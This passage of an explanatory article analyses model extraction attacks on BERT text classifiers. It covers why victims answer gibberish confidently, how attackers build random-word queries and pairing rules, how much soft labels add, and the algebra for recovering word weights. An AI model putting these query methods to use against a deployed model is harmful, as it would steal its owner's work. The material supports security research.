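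BERT-large, which Krishna and colleagues used as the basis for their victim models, behaved much the same on MNLI. It gave 78.2% of inputs the same label after their words were shuffled, with an average confidence of 95.0%. Its confidence fell to its lowest average, 79.0%, on inputs in which the less important half of the tokens had been replaced with an important one.

Better calibration on real text didn't solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues retrained the MNLI model with two standard methods that bring confidence closer to accuracy. The average mismatch on real pairs fell from 0.11 to 0.06 with one method and 0.05 with the other. But the share of labels that stayed the same after the word-order changes fell only from 82.4% to 81.9% and 80.4%, respectively. We would expect this if training on real text doesn't determine how a model responds to gibberish.

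To check whether the altered texts were meaningless, Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 900 of them and 900 originals. The workers called 94% of the shuffled texts incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the originals. Other workers tried to do the tasks, reconstructing each input as well as they could. Their accuracy fell from 77% to 35% on MNLI and from 83% to 49% on SST-2, close to guessing.

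The SST-2 figure is only a little surprising, because the sentiment of a shuffled review is often still clear. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "the film thrilling performances are 's", and most readers would guess that the critic liked the film. A text can be ungrammatical, even incomprehensible as a sentence, and still contain good evidence about its label. *ShufText* (Taware, Varat and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about a banking chatbot that receives "bank balance my what is". The original label is plainly the best guess, and only the high probability needs explaining.

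Pham and colleagues tested models based on BERT, RoBERTa and a related network, ALBERT, on shuffled inputs from six two-class tasks. They kept only examples that a model had classified correctly before shuffling, in equal numbers for each class. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and a model that got no information from the shuffled text would score 50%.

| Task | Accuracy after shuffling | Confidence before | Confidence after |
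|---|---|---|---|
| Does this text answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 84.0% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Same meaning? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Same question? (QQP) | 83.2% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Does one text imply the other? (RTE) | 75.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Is the sentence acceptable English? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 0.93 | 0.95 |

On the first five tasks, between 75% and 90% of correct predictions stayed the same after the words were shuffled, and confidence fell by one to three points. CoLA is the exception because its training data include ungrammatical sentences labeled "unacceptable". The CoLA models correctly put most shuffled sentences in that class, so their high confidence there is justified. These networks can therefore detect scrambled word order when their training labels depend on it, but the other five tasks rarely require them to.

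Pretraining doesn't seem to cause this insensitivity to word order. Taware and colleagues shuffled SST-2 reviews and found that BERT-large kept 83% of its correct labels, while two older, simpler networks without pretraining kept 92% and 93%. When sorting shuffled questions into six types, BERT kept 67% and the simpler networks kept 86% and 94%. BERT was more sensitive to word order than the simpler networks, but its median probability on shuffled text still mostly stayed above 0.85.

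### Single words and shared words

If word order matters so little, the model's answer must depend mostly on the words themselves. Pham and colleagues tested this on SST-2 by estimating how much each word contributed to the answer. They used only reviews for which the model classified all five shuffled versions correctly, about 65% of the development set. When a word list marked the word that contributed most as positive, the review was positive every time, and when the list marked it as negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time.

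From this they estimate that one word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of SST-2 sentences. That may be somewhat high, because they seem to assume that the pattern also holds for the 43% of top words that weren't on the list. Still, a network that gives "thrilling" a large weight in a real review will probably do the same in a meaningless string. On four of the six tasks, shuffling the surrounding words barely changed how much each word contributed.

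When a task pairs two texts, a classifier can also use the words they share as a cue. Pham and colleagues found that 15 of the 144 attention heads in a RoBERTa model trained on QNLI matched similar words in the question and the answer, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their position. An attention head is a part of the network that lets each word draw information from others. On examples that the model had previously got right, switching off those 15 heads cut accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%.

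Word overlap alone can produce a confident prediction. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the second sentence of an MNLI pair with an alphabetical list of the words in the first, the model predicted "entailment" 90.5% of the time. For QQP, they reduced one question to a single token copied from the other, and the model classified 98.9% of these pairs as duplicates. One such pair was "How do I post a question in quora?" and "ora", which the model classified as duplicates with 99.98% confidence.

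### Strings that never were sentences

Most of this evidence comes from inputs that began as real sentences and kept their most useful words. Random-word queries are instead made of common Wikipedia words, which will seldom include anything like "thrilling" and may not all favor the same label.

An example from Gupta and colleagues shows how easily the two kinds of nonsense can be confused. Their model classified "CBS scare 1966 moviem GS at; 200b; NZ add" as positive with 99.98% confidence. The text looks like a random-word query, but it began as "old-form moviemaking at its best", and the program that altered it was designed to keep the tokens that mattered most to the model's prediction.

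Krishna and colleagues' published examples suggest that their victim sentiment model's confidence is lower and more variable when no such words remain. For six random-word strings, it was 76.5%, 80.2%, 85.2%, 86.7%, 99.5% and 99.6%. On MNLI, confidence for three random-word pairs was 98.8%, 99.9% and almost 100%. These are illustrative examples, so they can't establish a typical value.

The difference between the tasks fits the explanation from word cues. The two texts of an MNLI query differ in only three words, so they overlap heavily even though both are gibberish. Krishna and colleagues also paired gibberish texts in other ways, and the overlap drove the victim's answer. When they sampled the two texts independently, so that the texts shared few words, the victim almost always answered "neutral" or "contradiction". When the second text was a shuffled copy of the first, the victim usually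 answered "entailment".

A single random string has no overlap to exploit, but the small effects of its words can add up. A simple sentiment classifier might give every word a fixed weight and add the weights to get the logit gap. If the weights of ordinary words scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum over $n$ random words has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{n}$. For 25 words that is 2.5, and a gap of 2.5 gives a confidence of 92%. The string doesn't need any emotional words, and a longer string tends to get a more confident answer because the weights rarely cancel exactly. BERT does more than add up weights, but if SST-2 is close to linear, as Shafran and colleagues suspect, the sum is a reasonable first approximation.

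The sketch also explains how a classifier can be both confident and arbitrary. Small weights on neutral words have little effect on real reviews, so training doesn't fix them precisely, and two victims could easily end up with different ones. Krishna and colleagues found that their five SQuAD victims disagreed on nonsense. They compare this with earlier work in which disagreement among several networks was a better warning of unfamiliar input than any single network's confidence.

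### Current language models

Many developers now classify text by prompting a general language model instead of fine-tuning BERT. If its output is unrestricted, the model can generate a reply saying that a text makes no sense. But developers often apply a softmax only to the scores of a fixed list of labels, which divides all the probability among those labels, as in a fine-tuned BERT classifier.

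Language models can also state their confidence in words, which may differ greatly from the output probability. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks. They calculated the probability of the chosen label among the allowed labels and asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Across individual examples, the two measures had an average correlation of only 0.135. In models trained to follow instructions, output probabilities were often concentrated near 1, which leaves little variation for a stated score to track.

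*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-following models with 3 to 9 billion parameters also state almost maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of a model's output probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better than its stated confidence does. Both papers used ordinary questions, though, so they show only that current models share BERT's general overconfidence.

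Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, studied a more similar problem, clinical descriptions that fit none of the available diagnoses. They had a language model write imaginary cases of each diagnosis, instead of asking it to choose one, and measured how similar the real description was to those cases. When a description matched none of the diagnoses, their method spread its probability widely. Like a radial basis function network, the method depends on distance from known examples, and a text far from all of them provides no basis for favoring one label.

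Experiments that damage the meaning of a prompt give mixed results. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) replaced words in prompts with random words of the same part of speech, which turned "Where is Paris located?" into "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" A model could still answer "France". But on a tweet-sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 85% when they substituted synonyms and 15% when they substituted random words. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the model presumably often failed to give a valid label, whereas a BERT classifier always gives one. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy on the same task rose from 33% with synonyms to 83% with random words, which is hard to explain. On an inference task, both models did worse with random words. Shaib and colleagues measured only accuracy, so we can't tell how confident the models were in their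 wrong answers.

Much larger models also rely more on words than on word order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave reasoning models a written solution to a competition mathematics problem and asked for the final answer. When the solution's words were shuffled, the models still got 62% to 90% right. When the words were replaced with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, the models got at most 2.7% right. Shuffling the smaller tokens that make up words, which breaks up the words themselves, left two models with accuracies of 1.3% and 3.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B tolerated shuffled words just as well before instruction training as after it, so the tolerance probably comes from pretraining.

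A model isn't neutral even when its input contains no relevant words. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) studied five language models of a newer type, which fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. It measured which of two label words each model favoured before seeing any examples, partly by using prompts with no content to classify. The models had clear built-in preferences. When given examples, they sometimes began to answer with one label almost regardless of the input, and in 33 of 45 such cases it was the label the model had already favoured. The frequency of the two words in ordinary text predicted the winning label in only 7 of 14 cases, no better than chance, so the preference must come from the model itself.

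## What do the victim's answers to nonsense reveal?

A student learns from the way the victim's answers change when the input changes. Suppose a sentiment classifier answered "negative" with 99% confidence to every random string an attacker sent. A student could match those answers perfectly by adjusting the constant term in its output layer and ignoring the text, so it would learn nothing about sentiment, however confident the answers were.

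The cross-entropy loss offers a way to measure this. Let $p(x)$ be the victim's probabilities for query $x$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of those vectors over all $n$ queries. The best student that ignores its input outputs $\bar p$ every time, and its average loss is the entropy of $\bar p$, written $H(\bar p)$. A student that matches every answer exactly has an average loss equal to the average entropy of the answers. The difference,

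$$G = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} H(p(x)),$$

is the most that a student can gain by reading the queries. Information theorists call it the mutual information between query and label. The table works it out for three imaginary victims.

| Answers to random strings | Confidence | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Negative" every time | 99% | 0 |
| "Negative" half the time, "positive" half the time | 99% | 0.64 |
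| "Negative" half the time, "positive" half the time | 60% | 0.02 |

With two labels, $G$ can't exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A victim that is always 99% confident can give a student either almost that much or nothing.

The answers also have to vary for reasons that apply to real text, which a large $G$ does not guarantee. A victim that answered "positive" whenever a string had an even number of letters would also score close to 0.69, but a student that learned this rule would be useless on film reviews.

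In *Marich*, Karmakar and Basu (2023) built an attack around a similar idea. They define "max-information" extraction and choose queries from public data that have high entropy and reduce the mismatch between victim and copy. With roughly 1,000 to 8,500 queries, their copies reached 60–95% of the victims' accuracy. Krishna and colleagues didn't select individual queries this way in their main experiments, but they found that how the queries were generated mattered a great deal.

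### Building pairs that get different answers

MNLI has three labels, and which one the victim gives depends largely on how the attacker pairs the two texts. Krishna and colleagues tried several pairing rules and measured each copy's accuracy on real MNLI pairs, where guessing is right about a third of the time.

| How the second text is made | First text is random words | First text is a Wikipedia sentence |
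|---|---|---|
| Independently of the first | 54.6% | 52.0% |
| By shuffling the first | 66.6% | 56.1% |
| By replacing 1 word | 76.7% | 72.8% |
| By replacing 2 words | 77.0% | 74.6% |
| By replacing 3 words | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| By replacing 4 words | 77.7% | 76.5% |

The first two rules produce lopsided answers, because the victim rarely predicts "entailment" when the two texts share few words and usually predicts it when one is a shuffled copy of the other. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, describe the shortcut behind this as assuming that a text implies any sentence made from its own words. Replacing a few words produces pairs between these extremes, and the victim gives all three labels in reasonable numbers.

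If 95% of a confident victim's answers were "entailment" and the rest were split evenly between the other two labels, $G$ would be about 0.23. If all three labels were equally common, it would be about 1.10. These shares are illustrative, but they show how much a student loses when one label dominates.

Grammar seems to matter much less than overlap. Copies trained on pairs of unrelated Wikipedia sentences, all in good English, reached only 52.0% accuracy, while those trained on gibberish with three words replaced reached 78.1%. The random-word figures in the table slightly favor the attacker, because the words came from MNLI's own vocabulary. When the first text used words from Wikipedia's full vocabulary, accuracy was 74.6%. Limiting them to the 10,000 most common words raised it to 76.3%, the figure in the main experiment, probably because MNLI's training data shaped the victim's response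 to common words more than to rare ones.

Krishna and colleagues print four Wikipedia-based MNLI queries as examples. The victim labeled two "entailment", one "neutral" and one "contradiction", all with more than 98% confidence. A student trained on answers like these has to learn what distinguishes pairs with different labels.

### Making a string of words look like a question

On SQuAD, the main improvement came from adding a suitable first word and a question mark to the words sampled from the passage. The table gives the copies' F1 on real questions.

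| Passage | Sampled words only | With opening word and question mark |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraph | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| Random words, drawn by frequency | 71.0 | 79.1 |
| Same, with SQuAD's paragraph lengths | 70.7 | 80.7 |
| Random words, all equally likely, with SQuAD's paragraph lengths | 52.8 | 72.6 |

The program chose the first word from a list of 22. Nine were question words such as "who" and "when", and the others included "according" and "during", presumably because real questions often start with those words too.

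The victim's answers depend heavily on question words. In Feng and colleagues' example about the Broncos, a model's confidence in its answer collapsed only when they deleted "Where". If an attacker's questions rarely contain such words in their usual place, the student has little chance to learn how the victim responds to them. A "when" in front of gibberish may push the victim towards a number or a date, and the student could usefully copy that tendency even if the passage is meaningless. Krishna and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

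Drawing words by frequency instead of uniformly raised F1 from 72.6 to 80.7 for passages of the same length. Uniform sampling produces passages with hardly any "the" or "of", and a SQuAD model may need such words to find where a phrase begins and ends. But paragraphs from SQuAD gave no advantage over other Wikipedia paragraphs when the questions were only sampled words (81.1 and 81.7 F1).

### Why random words failed on BoolQ

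BoolQ is the only task in the study on which the student learned nothing from random words. In the published example, the victim answered "yes" to a nonsense question about a nonsense passage with 99.58% probability, so lack of confidence wasn't the problem there. Krishna and colleagues suggest two possible causes: a yes-or-no answer provides little information about such a complex task, and the victim was weak to begin with.

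A yes-or-no answer, as in BoolQ, carries at most one bit. A SQuAD answer is one stretch of a passage, and a 100-word passage contains 5,050 possible stretches, so an answer could in principle carry up to about 12 bits. The SQuAD attack also used nine times as many queries as the BoolQ attack. SST-2 has only two labels too, but the student had seven times as many answers to learn from as on BoolQ. Single words also often decide sentiment, while the right answer in BoolQ depends on how the question relates to the passage.

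The results with other training data fit this explanation. A model trained on a tenth of the real BoolQ examples, with correct labels, reached only 63.3%. A copy trained on the same number of Wikipedia queries reached 62.1%, the score it would have got by always giving the same answer. With ten times the original number of queries, the Wikipedia copy reached 70.3%. Learning BoolQ therefore seems to take many examples of any kind, and random words make each example even less useful. The victim's weakness may also have contributed, because its answers reflect less of the task than the SST-2 victim's do, but the experiments don't separate the two causes.

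Random words can also fail on easier tasks. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* used them to query small text classifiers that lacked BERT's pretraining and returned only hard labels. After 100,000 random-word queries, the copies agreed with their victims on 53.2% of IMDB reviews, 35.5% of news articles and 21.6% of questions in a six-way classification task. With about 89,000 Wikipedia sentences instead, agreement was 86.4%, 90.1% and 77.8%. The paper attributes the similar failure of random noise on image classifiers to an uneven spread of labels in the victims' answers. The same thing may have happened with text, since 53.2% on a two-label task is close to what a copy that always gave the same answer would get.

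### Which part of an answer belongs to the task?

Even when the answers vary, some of the variation has nothing to do with the task. An attacker with one victim can't tell how much, but a researcher can train several victims and compare them. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims with different seeds. The victims' answers matched each other at 96.9 F1 on their own training questions and at 41.2 F1 on random-word queries.

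The seed changes only the random parts of training, such as the output layer's starting weights, so when the victims give different answers, at least some of those answers must depend on the seed. An answer they all give probably reflects something they have in common. If seed-dependent answers almost never matched, an agreement of 41.2 would mean that very roughly two-fifths of the answers to random-word queries came from what the victims share.

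Some of what the victims share may come from the pretrained BERT they all started from, rather than from learning the task. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which compares BERT models pretrained with different seeds, reports that classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model agreed on over 90% of ordinary test examples on nearly every task. Changing the pretraining seed lowered this agreement by only 1–2 points. On MNLI-style pairs designed to defeat shortcuts, the same change lowered agreement from 88% to 82%. Some of the agreement on unusual inputs therefore comes from shared pretraining.

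Random choices in training also affect a model's predictions on grammatical sentences. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the output layer's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The models behaved similarly on ordinary MNLI pairs, with accuracy ranging from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two of them gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 test pairs and wrong on another 526.

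McCoy and colleagues then tried pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. They think training can end in many solutions that fit the data equally well. An attacker copies whichever solution the victim happened to reach.

Models agree more on other kinds of nonsense. *EFSG* (2020) uses a program to evolve nonsense sentences that fool one fine-tuned BERT model, then tests them on others fine-tuned in the same way. The other models misclassified 99% of the sentences on CoLA and 97% on MRPC. By the paper's stricter count of fooling sentences, the overlap was about 40% on CoLA and 60% on MRPC. Agreement is much easier to reach on these tasks than on SQuAD because they have only two labels, and the program had also searched for extreme cases.

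If copies do well on real text because of what the victims' answers have in common, then queries on which the victims agree more should make better training data. Krishna and colleagues tested this by making ten times as many queries as the original SQuAD dataset had questions and ranking them by how closely the five victims agreed. Copies trained on the highest-ranked queries consistently beat copies trained on the same number of random or low-ranked ones, and the difference was especially large for small training sets.

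Krishna and Papernot describe these as queries that the victim classifies with confidence. That description is misleading because the ranking used agreement among five models, and a single victim can be very confident in an answer that would change with another random seed. Krishna and Papernot suggest that high-agreement queries lie closer to real data. They also point out that the ranking isn't a practical attack, since an attacker would need answers from several versions of the victim and a large pool of queries to filter.

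### How much do the probabilities add?

An interface that returns only the most probable label hides the victim's confidence. Krishna and colleagues repeated three of their attacks with only these labels, using Wikipedia queries.

| Task | Accuracy with soft labels | Accuracy with hard labels | Agreement with soft labels | Agreement with hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.4% | 91.3% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
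| MNLI | 77.8% | 77.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| BoolQ | 66.8% | 66.0% | 72.5% | 73.0% |

The student lost less than a point of accuracy on every task when trained on hard labels instead of soft ones. This makes sense if most answers are very confident, because a soft label such as (0.998, 0.002) is almost the same training target as the hard label (1, 0). The published random-word answers on SST-2 were often less confident, so hard labels might reduce accuracy more there, but Krishna and colleagues didn't test this.

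Probabilities can help much more on other tasks. In *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, attackers sent 10,000 ordinary photographs to each of four image classifiers, and access to the full probabilities raised agreement by 3 to 14 points. More queries can make up for missing probabilities, at least with a simple victim. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) copied logistic regression models using only their labels on randomly chosen data. Each label shows which side of the boundary a point is on. On one income-prediction task, the extraction error fell from 0.342 to 0.005 over five increasing query budgets.

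Some of the information that soft labels add is unrelated to any real task. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) shows this with a teacher built on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned one of 1,000 classes. A student with the same architecture trained on the teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences, then correctly classified some of the remaining ones, which it had never seen.

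The correct classes in the data followed no pattern, so a hard label that only repeated one sequence's class would not help the student with the others. But the small probabilities in the soft labels depend on all the weights in which the teacher had stored its 6,000 answers. A student can use these probabilities to reconstruct accidents of the teacher's training as well as anything useful.

In Krishna and colleagues' results, switching to hard labels lowered agreement more than accuracy on SST-2 and MNLI. We would expect this if soft labels mostly help the student copy the victim's peculiarities. But the differences are about half a point, and the pattern reverses on BoolQ.

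In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), four student language models were trained only on number sequences written by a teacher model, without access to its probabilities. All four improved on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Training on the teacher's ordinary-language responses worked better. The numbers contain no science, so the improvement presumably comes from statistical traces of the teacher in its choice of numbers. The students never saw an answer to a science question, whereas a student trained on random-word queries at least sees the victim perform its usual task.

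### Can people predict the answers?

The pairing rules might have accidentally created a sensible interpretation for the queries that all five SQuAD victims answered identically. Krishna and colleagues checked this with fifteen graduate students who didn't know the purpose of the study, giving each set of twenty questions to three students.

| Questions | Exact match with the expected answer | F1 with the expected answer | F1 between annotators |
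|---|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD questions | 77% | 85 | 93.3 |
| Wikipedia queries, victims unanimous | 23% | 33 | 45.3 |
| Random-word queries, victims unanimous | 22% | 32 | 29.9 |

For real questions, the expected answer is the one given in SQuAD, and for the others it is the answer all the victims gave. In interviews, the annotators said that they had looked for words from the question in the passage, then picked a name or other entity nearby. This strategy explains some of the victims' answers, but most remained mysterious to the annotators.

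Annotators' low agreement with the victims is less striking given the last column, which shows that on random-word queries they agreed with each other only about as well. The task was hardly well defined for people either. Annotators agreed with each other even less (11.7 F1) on random-word queries for which the five victims had all given completely different answers. The sets are small, but the difference suggests that queries the victims answer consistently contain some cues that people notice too. The victims use these cues, and probably others, far more consistently than people do.

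### Training on shuffled sentences

Training on random-word queries removes word order, replaces the task's vocabulary and uses the victim's answers instead of human labels. Gupta and colleagues changed only the word order. They shuffled the words in real examples, kept the original labels, trained RoBERTa on the shuffled examples and tested it on normal sentences. For tasks with two texts per example, they shuffled only one.

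| Task | Trained on normal text | Trained on shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.3% | 84.6% |
| SNLI | 90.7% | 89.4% |
| QQP | 94.0% | 92.2% |
| MRPC | 89.5% | 84.8% |
| SST-2 | 94.0% | 92.0% |

A model fine-tuned only on reviews with shuffled words can come within two points of the normal SST-2 score. Copies trained on random words lost three points on SST-2, so missing word order alone could account for most of that loss. On MNLI, shuffling lowered the score by less than three points, while random-word copies lost 9.5. The rest of that loss must come mainly from the unfamiliar words, the artificial pairs and the victim's sometimes arbitrary labels. The shuffling and random-word results come from separate studies that used different pretrained models, so this comparison is only rough.

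One objection is that RoBERTa learned normal word order in pretraining and might unscramble the sentences, much as a reader does with "bank balance my what is". *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In its experiments, models pretrained on shuffled sentences still reached high accuracy after fine-tuning on many tasks, including some designed to be difficult for models that ignore word order. The paper attributes this to statistics about which words occur together.

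A high score on SST-2 or MNLI doesn't show that a model uses word order, because a model trained without word order scores nearly as high. Word order can still help, however. When Pham and colleagues gave RoBERTa extra training to make it more sensitive to word order, its results improved on most of the tasks, though not on SST-2.

The experiments all used models from around 2021 or earlier. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that changing the order of the input almost always lowered the accuracy of newer language models. Some of its evidence comes from rearranging the options in multiple-choice questions, which is quite different from scrambling a sentence.

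An undemanding benchmark makes an extracted model look like a more complete copy than it is. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models had nearly identical MNLI scores, although some never detected the change in meaning when subject and object were swapped and others usually did. A copy could lose that ability entirely with little effect on its measured accuracy. Krishna and colleagues propose using the number of queries needed to copy a model as a measure of its dataset's complexity. SST-2 would then count as far simpler than BoolQ, because copying a model trained on it takes few queries.

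## Why can agreement on nonsense carry over to real text?

A classifier uses the same parameters for every input, so its answers to random strings depend on many of the parameters that determine its answers to film reviews. An attacker who can work out those parameters from its answers to random strings can predict its answers to reviews. If the victim model is very simple, the attacker can do this exactly with a few lines of algebra.

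### Solving for word weights

Suppose again that a sentiment classifier adds up a fixed weight for each word in a text, and that it also adds a constant called the bias. The total is the "positive" logit minus the "negative" logit. When there are only two classes, people usually call this difference the logit. The weights are +2.0 for "superb", −1.5 for "dull" and +0.2 for "table", and the bias is −0.1.

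The attacker doesn't know these numbers and sends four short queries. For each one, the victim returns the probability $p$ of "positive", which the attacker converts to a logit with $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. In the table, $s$, $d$ and $t$ are the weights of the three words and $b$ is the bias.

| Query | Probability of "positive" | Logit | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb table | 0.891 | 2.1 | $s + t + b = 2.1$ |
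| dull table | 0.198 | −1.4 | $d + t + b = -1.4$ |
| superb dull | 0.599 | 0.4 | $s + d + b = 0.4$ |
| table | 0.525 | 0.1 | $t + b = 0.1$ |

Subtracting the last equation from the first gives $s = 2.0$, and subtracting it from the second gives $d = -1.5$. The third equation then gives $b = -0.1$, and the last gives $t = 0.2$.

The attacker can now predict the victim's answer to a text they never sent. For "dull dull superb", the logit is $2(-1.5) + 2.0 - 0.1 = -1.1$, so the probability of "positive" is 0.25. The prediction is exact, and would be for any other text made from these three words. The queries didn't need to be reviews, because the victim applies the same weights to every text.

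This is the attack that Tramèr and colleagues used on logistic regression, with words as the features. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the model has 10,001 unknowns, and any 10,001 queries are enough to solve for them if none of the resulting equations follows from the others. If "superb" and "table" always appeared together, the attacker could find the sum of their weights but not each weight. Random sampling makes this unlikely. The 67,349 queries that Krishna and colleagues sent to their SST-2 victim would provide more than six equations for every unknown.

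Uniform sampling also makes every word appear about equally often, which helps when measuring thousands of separate weights. Krishna and colleagues found that uniform sampling worked best for SST-2 and MNLI, but not for SQuAD.

The equations can't determine the weight of a word that never appears in a query. Suppose the victim's weight for "tedious" is −1.8. No equation contains that weight, so any value fits the answers equally well, and a student trained by gradient descent leaves it at its initial value. If that value is zero, the student gives "tedious table" a logit of +0.1 and labels it positive, while the victim's logit is −1.7. A student built on BERT might do better, since pretraining has probably given "tedious" and "dull" similar representations.

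### With hard labels only

If the victim returns only the preferred class, the four answers are "positive", "negative", "positive" and "positive". The equations turn into inequalities:

$$s + t + b > 0, \qquad d + t + b < 0, \qquad s + d + b > 0, \qquad t + b > 0$$

The first two show that "superb" has a higher weight than "dull", but many different sets of weights satisfy all four. One set has +5.0 for "superb", −1.0 for "dull", +0.3 for "table" and no bias. A student with these weights matches every label the attacker received, but it gives "dull dull superb" a logit of +3.0 and so classifies it as positive, while the victim classifies it as negative.

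More queries narrow the possible values of the weights and bias. If the attacker also sends "dull dull superb", the answer adds the inequality $2d + s + b < 0$, which rules out that student. The attacker can keep locating the decision boundary more precisely this way, but hard labels can never show how confident the victim is, because doubling all the weights and the bias changes the confidence and leaves every label unchanged.

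An attacker who only wants correct labels doesn't need the scale. This may partly explain why training on hard labels lowered the accuracy of Krishna and colleagues' copies by less than a point, given that the copies had thousands of answers to learn from rather than four.

### What random words miss

BERT does more than add up word weights. For example, "not dull" is mild praise, even though "dull" is negative and "not" isn't positive. We can imitate this by giving the victim a weight of −0.3 for "not" and adding 3.0 whenever "not" comes directly before "dull". Its logit for "not dull" is then $-0.3 - 1.5 - 0.1 + 3.0 = 1.1$, a 75% probability of "positive". A student that has learned the weight of each word perfectly, but was never trained on the pair, gets a logit of −1.9, a 13% probability.

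How often would random-word queries contain this pair? The real queries varied in length, but suppose for simplicity that all 67,349 have 25 words, drawn uniformly from 10,000. A given word then appears about

$$\frac{67{,}349 \times 25}{10{,}000} \approx 168$$

times. Each query has 24 pairs of neighbouring words, and there are $10{,}000^2$ possible pairs, so a given pair appears about

$$\frac{67{,}349 \times 24}{10{,}000^2} \approx 0.016$$

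times. The student will almost certainly never see "not dull". Even the largest SST-2 attack, with ten times as many queries, raises the expected number only to 0.16, and it would take about four million queries to reach one.

A single word's 168 appearances are plenty for estimating its weight. The rest of each string acts as noise, and averaging over 168 strings shrinks it by a factor of about 13. If word combinations shift the victim's logits unpredictably by around 2, the attacker can still estimate each word's weight to within roughly 0.15. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026), a statistics paper, describes the same trade-off in general terms. Additive models extrapolate easily to combinations that never occurred in training, but they cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another.

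The problem is a little less severe than the pair count suggests, because a network needn't learn a separate number for every pair. The word "not" also appears directly before another word about 162 times, and a student that already treats "dull", "tedious" and "boring" alike could learn one rule for all of them. But if only 2% of the 10,000 words express a clear opinion, only about three of those 162 examples would help.

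This fits how the results varied across tasks. The random-word copies lost the least performance on SST-2, where the answer depends mostly on which words occur, and far more on the tasks that depend on how words relate to one another.

The pairing rule for MNLI partly makes up for this. Two independent random strings of 25 words have only 0.06 matching words on average, so the student would get few examples of how the victim responds when a word occurs in both texts. The rule instead makes the second text a copy of the first with three words replaced, so about 22 words match in each of the hundreds of thousands of queries.

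The copy gets almost no training in meaning from these queries. Recognising a contradiction may depend on the fact that "asleep" and "awake" are opposites. Across 392,702 queries with three replacements each, the chance that "awake" ever replaces "asleep" is about 1%. If a copy handles such pairs correctly, it presumably relies on what BERT learned about the words in pretraining.

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021) gives some further evidence that relations take longer to learn. In it, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues trained students on small numbers of Wikipedia queries, which they made with Krishna and colleagues' program. The table shows accuracy when the victim and student are both 12-layer BERT-base models. The larger number of queries is about a tenth the size of each task's training set.

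| Task | Victim | Copy after 1,536 queries | Copy after more queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.5% (6,734 queries) |
| News topics (AG News) | 95.5% | 87.6% | 89.7% (12,000) |
| Inference (MNLI) | 84.6% | 37.5% | 70.6% (39,270) |

After 1,536 queries, the copies already do well on sentiment and news topics, where single words are strong clues to the label. On MNLI, the copy barely beats the 33% expected from guessing, and none of the five other pretrained models tested did better. We would expect this from the pair count, but it doesn't prove that word relations are the cause, because MNLI might just need more examples of every kind.

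### Why the standard bound is useless for sentences

Word weights explain the transfer from nonsense to real text only if the victim is roughly additive. Is there a more general guarantee, one that covers any victim and any student? There is a standard one. As before, $D_V$ is the distribution of real inputs and $D_S$ the distribution of queries. Let $e(x)$ be 1 if the two models disagree on $x$ and 0 if they agree. Then

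$$\sum_x D_V(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x \frac{D_V(x)}{D_S(x)}\,D_S(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; M \sum_x D_S(x)\,e(x), \qquad M = \max_x \frac{D_V(x)}{D_S(x)}$$

The rate of disagreement on real inputs is at most $M$ times the rate on queries, where $M$ is the largest density ratio. If no input is more than twice as common among real inputs as among queries, $M$ is at most 2, and a copy that disagrees with its victim on 3% of queries disagrees on at most 6% of real inputs. *Progression* (2024), a paper on extrapolation in regression, traces this approach to Shimodaira (2000), who used the ratios to reweight training examples. Later work often assumes that the ratios are bounded.

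For sentences, $M$ is absurdly large. Consider only texts of 25 words. A random-word program produces any particular one with probability $10{,}000^{-25}$, or $10^{-100}$. Real reviews are far more predictable. Suppose each word has, on average, a 1-in-50 chance of following the words before it. A typical review then has a probability of about $50^{-25}$, and the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{10{,}000}{50}\right)^{25} = 200^{25} \approx 10^{57}$$

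The rate of disagreement can't exceed 100%, so the bound is informative only if the copy disagrees with the victim on fewer than one query in $10^{57}$. If even one review contains a word outside the list of 10,000, that review has zero probability under $D_S$, so $M$ is infinite.

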